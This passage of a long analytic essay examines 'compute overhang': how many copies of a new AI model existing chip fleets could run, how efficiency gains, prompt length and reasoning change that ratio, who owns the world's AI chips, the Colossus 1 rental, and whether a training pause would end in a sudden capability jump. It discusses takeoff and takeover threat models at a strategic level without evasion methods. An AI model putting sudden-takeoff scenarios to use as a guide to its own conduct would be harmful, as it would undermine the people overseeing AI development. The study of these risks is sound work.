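By this estimate, the ratio for the research team would be 330,000 instead of 250, and the company could do the work of all the world's software engineers 11 times over.

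The estimate is 1,300 times too high, mostly because it leaves out the prompts. The chips process 128 input tokens for each output token, or 129 tokens in total, which accounts for a factor of 129. The remaining factor of ten comes mainly from attention and from chips running below their peak speed. Even with 8,000-token prompts, using peak FLOP/s would overstate the ratio about 33 times.

Context length has a large enough effect to change most conclusions about overhangs. The company's ratio for the research team would be 10,000 with 8,000-token prompts, 3,000 with 25,000-token prompts, and 250 with 128,000-token prompts. Reusing cached prompts could raise the 250 to about 900 at most. The kind of AI that people fear most in an overhang works on its own for days and needs long contexts, so a fleet can run fewer copies of it than of any other kind.

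Heavy reasoning lowers the ratio further. If the new model matches a researcher only when it thinks for ten times as many tokens, the ratio falls from 250 to 25. If it also needs a hundred attempts at each problem to get one good answer, the ratio falls to 0.25. The company could then demonstrate the capability on a few problems but not run even one research team. An impressive laboratory result is therefore weak evidence of an overhang until we know how many tokens it took.

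### What a tenfold efficiency gain does

The ratio can rise without any new chips. If researchers find a way to do the same tasks with a tenth of the computing, the fleet can support ten times as many AI workers. But not every tenfold gain has that effect. The table applies three of them to the company's fleet, with 128,000-token prompts:

| Change | Ratio for 1,000 researchers | Ratio for 30 million engineers |
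|---|---|---|
| No change | 250 | 0.008 |
| Each task takes a tenth of the tokens | 2,500 | 0.08 |
| Each token takes a tenth of all the computing | 2,500 | 0.08 |
| Only the arithmetic for the weights falls to a tenth | About 280 | 0.009 |

The last change barely helps because most of the arithmetic at this length goes into attention. By a rough calculation for Kimi on one rack, the weights take 11 milliseconds per request and attention takes about 77, so cutting the weights' time to 1 millisecond only reduces the total from about 88 to 78. A model with a tenth of the active parameters would therefore need much less compute for short chats but would add little to the overhang for long agentic work.

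How suddenly a gain arrives matters as much as its size. The wiki entry by pedrochaves and colleagues cites, as a clear case of an overhang, a production planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. But the gain from algorithms averaged only about a factor of two per year over those 15 years, so planners had plenty of time to find uses for it. Researchers have measured gains of 3 to 13-fold a year for language models, and at those rates a tenfold gain takes between 11 months and about two years.

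Efficiency also improves most for capabilities that are no longer new. Newman quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who expects the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to be very cheap within a year but doesn't expect the model's successor to cost less than Mythos did. So the ratio tends to be lowest when a capability first appears, and it grows while customers are getting used to the capability.

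An AI that does AI research could shorten this delay. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post uses "post-AGI compute overhang" for the gap between the first human-level AI, which will probably be inefficient, and the better designs it could help discover. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers a millionfold gain in what researchers can achieve with the same hardware. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that such a gain might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company could then go from 30,000 AIs to 30 million. Tokens per second would rise only 4,000-fold, so much of the gain would make the AIs better and faster rather than more numerous.

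Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. But a data center runs many copies at once. The company's racks would draw about 680 megawatts for 250,000 AI workers, or 2.7 kilowatts each, compared with roughly 100 watts for a person. Matching human efficiency would enlarge this overhang by a factor of 27. A better design might enlarge it further, since evolution is unlikely to have found the most efficient one, but the comparison with people doesn't show that anyone will find such a design soon.

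### From a large overhang to a sudden jump

The argument that a large overhang would make AI's effects arrive suddenly has four premises:

1. A new model can do valuable work that no earlier model could do.
2. The first use of the model needs only a small part of the chips that could run it.
3. The owner can switch the other chips to the new model within days or weeks.
4. Many copies get much more done than a few.

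If all four are true, the amount of new work AI does can rise by a large factor soon after training ends. With a ratio of 250, the company in the example could go from one research team to 250 as fast as it could switch its chips over. If the ratio were 1, it would have to wait for its serving capacity to grow 250-fold, which would take about 4.5 years if capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 3.6 years if it grows 4.6-fold.

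Switching chips to a new model is technically easy, because the model is a file and the GPUs that ran the old model can usually run the new one. Even a model ten times the size of Kimi would fit in a GB200 rack. There may be a commercial obstacle if the owner has promised the chips to customers.

Whether many copies get much more done is less clear. One of devrandom's critics thought the evidence so far suggested that a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 would not be as smart as a much later model. The critic expected large groups of AIs to resemble human organisations, which do more work than one person but aren't much smarter. But devrandom notes that a developer can train one copy on something new and give the result to all the others at once, which no human organisation can do. When work divides easily, such as searching a million programs for security flaws, the copies hardly need to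 cooperate, so doubling their number would nearly double the work done. Extra copies would help much less with research in which each step depends on the last.

### The objection that capability arrives gradually

The first premise has attracted the most criticism. If extra hardware makes AI more useful, developers should already have used it to improve their weaker models. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* wrote that it would be surprising if such an easy improvement were still unused when AI reached human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise argues that Bostrom's overhang requires researchers to "leave money on the table", since developers would probably already be running any promising AI on about as much hardware as they could get.

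On this view, each new model arrives when its predecessor already fills the fleet, so replacing the old model is an ordinary product upgrade. If the old model completed 60 percent of the tasks that customers gave it and the new one completes 70 percent at the same cost, switching the whole fleet raises the amount of finished work by a sixth.

Another reader replied that ability might come in a discrete jump. For example, a weaker AI might be unable to read, and so get nothing from having the whole internet available. The same reader acknowledged that anyone who makes this argument has to explain why ability would jump, and can't point to the overhang as the reason. A human-level AI might also earn or steal the money for more hardware, but this would matter mainly to a tiny project and much less to one that already had a government's resources.

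*If Anyone Builds It* defends the jump by analogy with the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence, which was gradual from one generation to the next but too fast for other animals to adapt to. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large discontinuity convincing, but treats the question as open.

The argument may not need a discontinuity, because steady improvement can still produce a steep rise in finished work. If a task has 500 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a model that gets 99 percent of the steps right will complete the task less than 1 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 3 percent at 99.3 percent accuracy per step, 13 percent at 99.6 percent, and 61 percent at 99.9 percent. If these were successive models a few months apart, the last would complete more than four times as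 many tasks as the one before, on the same fleet. In practice the rise would be less steep, because users of the weaker models would divide the work into shorter pieces and check each one.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* similarly concludes that, even if progress is continuous, AI might go from being able to automate 20 percent of tasks across the economy to all of them in less than a year. That describes what AI could readily do. How much work it actually does would depend on deployment decisions and other bottlenecks, and a large overhang removes only the bottleneck in chip supply.

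Recent history fits the gradual view better as far as idle hardware is concerned. Newman says there was an enormous overhang before ChatGPT, because factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Companies spent years using up that surplus, and by 2026 they were short of chips. The industry no longer fits Sandberg's scenario, in which powerful computers are already available before anyone invents the software.

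But a full fleet can still be very large compared with what a new use needs. In the example, even if the old model's customers had been using every one of the company's chips, a team of 1,000 AI researchers would need only 0.4 percent of them. The company could start such a team almost at once without its customers noticing much. To run all 250 teams, it would have to take every chip away from its paying customers.

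## Whether a fleet already in full use still leaves an overhang

By 2026 the leading developers had more work than their chips could handle, so few idle chips would have been available to run a better model. Whether that rules out an overhang depends on how easily companies can move busy chips from one job to another.

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Steve Newman compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. AI had similar reserves before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Chip factories could switch to AI chips, huge amounts of digital text were available for training, and people already did most office work on computers. Newman expects these reserves to run low. He cites a forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. Taking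 the remaining 31 percent would then raise AI's supply by less than half, and further growth would have to come from new factories or better chips.

Newman also says AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. At the seven-month doubling time he gives, it would have grown only about 170-fold by May 2026. Even that slower growth can't continue for long if it depends on taking factories away from other products.

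People who still expect an overhang think it doesn't matter much that the fleet is full. They expect companies to move existing chips to whatever is worth most, and they think few current tasks are as valuable as the best use of a much better model.

Both views can be right, because Newman is describing how fast total computing power can grow and the other side is describing how fast part of it can be redirected. But the number of existing chips limits how much redirection can add. OpenAI used about 11 percent of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, so getting all the rest would have raised its computing power about ninefold. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year, and at that rate it would get the same increase in 19 months.

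### How many chips there are and who uses them

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. If the total sold has since grown by a factor of 2.6 to 3.3 a year, it reached roughly 50 to 60 million by December 2026.

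No one publishes this total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the group estimates it from earnings reports, company statements, analysts' figures and press reports on five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much of this computing power the five largest AI developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent interval | Largest uncertainty |
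|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | What its power figure covers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | The power figure comes from a rival |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Small, since two known sites hold most of its chips |

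The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million chips, which is 38 percent of the chips in operation if there were 16 million. If slower installation meant there were only 12 million, the share would be 51 percent, but the estimates for Google and Meta would also be lower. The five therefore probably had less than half of the world's running AI chips, though under some assumptions their share was close to half.

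*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the number of chips OpenAI had from the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought Nvidia's chips in the same mix as everyone else, and divides the capacity by the power each kind of chip uses. It gives a 10 percent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other equipment, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips. As a check, Epoch AI repeated the estimate using OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million, very close to the main estimate.

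Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo from OpenAI to its investors. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them, since many are Amazon's and Google's own designs. OpenAI may also have been wrong about its competitor's capacity.

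The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta involve more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that 69 percent were running and that DeepMind used 46 percent of those. The last figure could be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent. Meta's AI lab competes for chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the split "vibe-sy".

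The rest of the world's chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and software for images, robots and biology. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. At that time, OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost everything they used.

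### What a developer can redirect, and how fast

A developer can reassign its research chips within days. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The hypothetical company in the previous section had a fleet of about that size, which could run 250 teams of 1,000 AI researchers on a model ten times as demanding as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's estimate of the mix implies that Blackwell chips provided about 63 percent of OpenAI's computing power. Counting only those chips, the research half could run roughly 160 such teams without taking any chips from customers. OpenAI would have to give up all the experiments and training runs it had planned for those chips, and the AI researchers would need some of the chips for their own experiments.

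Taking chips from customers is technically just as quick but reduces revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If revenue falls in proportion, taking away a tenth of the chips that serve customers would cost $18 million a day, or about $550 million a month. A company that believed it had an AI able to do the work of thousands of researchers would probably accept that loss. It could lose less by taking chips from free users first or moving some customers to a smaller model. The greater danger is that customers whose requests fail will go to a competitor and stay there.

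A developer doesn't control every chip that runs its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that developers may be unable to switch the chips behind these services to research. Those chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing power in 2025.

Older chips such as the H100 are poorly suited to running a large new model. The weights of a model with ten times Kimi's parameters take up 5 terabytes in 4-bit form. They would fill eight servers of eight H100s each, leaving almost no room for KV caches, and the slow links between servers would limit performance further. By Epoch AI's sales estimates, Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. These chips make up 18 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents, but on Li's index a GB300 equals about 25 H100s for agentic work, so together they could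 serve only about as many agents as 2,000 GB300 racks. That estimate is somewhat low because the H200 has more memory than the H100, but Nvidia sold about ten times as many GB300 racks in 2025 alone.

Moving to a different make of chip also requires new software. Anthropic already uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it could deploy a new model across most of its fleet fairly quickly. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia and would need to do more work before it could use a large block of TPUs. Getting a model to run at all may take weeks, and tuning it to run efficiently can take much longer.

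The risk of theft might also limit the fleet available to a new model. To serve a model from another company's data center, the developer has to put a copy of the weights there, and anyone who steals that copy can run the model. A developer might accept this risk for a model it already sells but refuse it for one it considers too dangerous to release. It might then run the new model only at a few highly secure sites, even if it could pay for many more.

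The table gives a rough idea of how much more OpenAI could have reached at the end of 2025 with more time and more cooperation from others. The times are guesses:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research chips | 0.9 million | Days | Stopping its own research |
| All of OpenAI's chips | 1.7 million | Days | Cutting off its customers |
| A large data center rented from someone else | 0.3 million more | Weeks to months | A willing owner and a high price |
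| The chips of all five developers | 6 million | Months or longer | An agreement among rivals, or a government order |
| Every AI chip in operation | 12 to 16 million | Probably years | Orders from several governments |

The bottom row is mostly theoretical. Meta, for example, uses about half of its AI chips to support an advertising business with over $200 billion in annual sales, and would be unlikely to give them up for the ordinary market rent. The users of much of the world's remaining capacity have similar reasons to keep it.

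### How Colossus 1 changed hands

Anthropic's rental of the Colossus 1 data center shows how quickly a large block of chips can move between rivals. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, built the site in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own Grok models. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic said it expected more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month".

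Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June. If so, Anthropic added the equivalent of 23 percent of its end-2025 fleet in less than four weeks. The chips were already installed and powered, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for a new building.

Anthropic used the new capacity to serve customers. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for its programming agent on most paid plans, according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It could hardly have used the same chips for a large research effort without lowering the limits again.

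But Colossus 1 is weak evidence that companies will give up busy chips. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for Grok because connecting it to two other campuses more than ten miles away was delayed, the network equipment was ageing, and the building contained several generations of chips. These problems matter most in training, where thousands of chips work in step and the slowest hold up the rest. In serving, each group of chips can answer its own requests, so a site that is awkward for training can still be useful to a company with many customers.

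SpaceX's next moves are better evidence. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's prospectus saying that the deal soon grew to include part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by late November SpaceX was making more than half of its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, and that Elon Musk, its chief executive, was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. At least some chips seem to have gone to whoever could earn the most with them.

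Anthropic paid a high price for the speed. Under the June terms, it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. An H100 rented for between $2.74 and $3.53 an hour that October, and many of the GPUs in the deal were H100s or only slightly newer. By October the companies had expanded the deal. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December.

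Capacity added quickly by renting can be lost on short notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Musk said that SpaceX had asked for a short term and had told Anthropic that it "might need it back" if computing power became very scarce. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, he said SpaceX would gladly take the chips back but that the opposite might happen (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

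SpaceX told regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. It had a reason to say so, since it was arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic. But if the claim is true, a developer with a much better model could outbid others for such chips within months, and could lose them just as fast to a higher bidder.

### How profits and overhangs affect each other

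Profitable serving makes an overhang larger, because companies can spend the revenue on chips. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. When either company trains a better model, it can run that model on chips that customers of older models helped pay for.

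Few companies could afford to keep such a fleet idle while they waited. At the $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent-hour that Epoch AI gives for long cloud contracts in 2025, 870,000 H100-equivalents would cost $10 to $12 billion a year. A developer without customers would have to raise that money from investors. Revenue from customers can cover the cost until a better use for the chips appears, so a large overhang is more likely to consist of chips already in use than of idle ones.

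High profits also make those chips more expensive to redirect. At a gross margin of 85 percent, like Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, every dollar spent on serving brings in $6.67 of revenue, so an internal use has to be worth more than that before the company gains by switching. At a 50 percent margin the threshold is only $2, and a company that barely covers its costs gives up almost no profit by switching. A developer with thin margins may therefore give its chips to AI researchers sooner than a more profitable rival would, even though the rival has more chips to redirect.

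An overhang also affects profits. Suppose a new model can do work worth twice as much per hour of chip time. A developer that moves its whole serving fleet to the new model can double its revenue without buying more chips, provided there is enough of that work. A developer with little capacity available for the new model would have to ration it or wait for more chips. But rivals with similar models can expand just as quickly, and the large supply of tokens then pushes prices down. The first developer's extra profit might last only until rivals catch up, while customers would keep the benefit of lower prices.

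Newman's crunch would weaken the first link between profits and chips. If factories can't make more chips, higher revenue raises what companies pay for them without adding many to the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic could still increase their own share. Epoch AI calculates that if the two had 20 percent of the world's computing power and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Outside reserves would shrink, but the two companies could redirect far more chips within days.

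### Whether a pause in training builds an overhang

The link between profits and chips matters most in debates over pausing AI development. Critics of a pause argue that if governments banned large training runs but let companies keep serving existing models, chips would pile up. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger models and run many copies of them, so AI might advance more suddenly than without the pause.

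Someone who expects this has to assume that:

- companies keep buying AI chips during the pause, because serving existing models pays for them
- developers can use those chips for training once the pause ends
- larger training runs quickly produce much more capable models
- the pause ends abruptly, or someone breaks it

How large the pile gets depends mainly on spending. Epoch AI points out that even flat spending would add to the world's stock of chips for years, and that chips have been getting about 30 percent more cost-effective a year. The stock tripled in 2025, so that year's sales came to about 13 million H100-equivalents. The table uses these figures for a hypothetical two-year pause starting at the end of 2025 and ignores chips that wear out. Its last column compares the increase with the growth in the largest training runs, which has been about fivefold a year since 2020:

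| Annual spending on chips during the pause | Stock after two years | Increase | Equivalent growth in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70 percent a year | 115 million | 5.7 times | 13 months |
| Stays at the 2025 level | 60 million | 3 times | 8 months |
| Falls to half of that level | 40 million | 2 times | 5 months |
| Stops | 20 million | None | None |

Without the pause, two years at the usual rate would have made the largest training runs 25 times bigger. So even in the first row, the jump at the end recovers only about half of the lost time. The pause still delays AI overall, but some of the later progress comes in a burst. The burst would be larger if researchers used the two years to find better training methods on small models, or if a developer put an unusually large share of its chips into one run. Up to 5.7 times as many chips would also be available to serve the resulting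 model.

The first assumption is the weakest. Going by the 2025 split, a ban on all research and training would free half of OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could double its service to customers without new ones. Demand would take less than four months to double if it kept growing tenfold a year, and nearly eight if it only tripled each year. Anthropic could go at least seven months without new chips at the faster growth rate and at least fourteen at the slower one, because serving accounted for at most 27 percent of its computing costs in early 2026. A ban on only final training runs would free fewer chips, since Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research.

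Demand might also grow more slowly with no better models to attract new customers, but many companies had barely begun to use the existing models by 2026, and cheaper tokens would bring in more customers. Developers' margins would probably shrink as competitors caught up with the best permitted model. Even a company that only breaks even on serving has to pay for the chips it uses, which limits the effect on chip sales, but it has no surplus for expanding ahead of demand.

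Investors may matter more than customers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. The companies would then need borrowing or savings to keep building. If lenders were relying on much better models for repayment, a long pause would make them cautious, and spending could fall to the level in one of the table's lower rows. It wouldn't fall immediately, because Anthropic alone has about $441 billion in infrastructure contracts that it can't cancel, and its suppliers have already ordered many of the chips. A short pause might therefore hardly affect purchases.

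Governments could limit chip sales as well as training. If they capped sales when the pause began, the stock of chips would stay near its starting level, and no surplus would build up. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, which makes sales easier to monitor than research. But a cap would hurt cloud companies and their customers, who may have no interest in training large models, so it would meet more resistance than a limit on a few developers. It would also need the cooperation of every country that can make the chips. And governments would still have to deal with the millions of chips companies already owned.

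In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in other technologies, meaning cases where progress jumped after an interruption because the inputs had kept improving. He found no clear example. One reply is that few other technologies are comparable. If a government banned faster aircraft, airlines would have no reason to stockpile more powerful engines, but a company that serves AI models has good reason to buy more and better chips even when it can't use them for training. Heninger's result should make people less confident that a pause in AI training would end in a sudden jump, but it doesn't rule one out.

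Even with a large stock of chips, a regulator could avoid a sudden jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. A threefold increase spread over a year, for example, would be slower than the fivefold growth that came before the pause. This works only if the regulator is still in control when the pause ends. If the pause collapses because one country withdraws or a developer trains in secret, whoever moves first can use all the chips it has.
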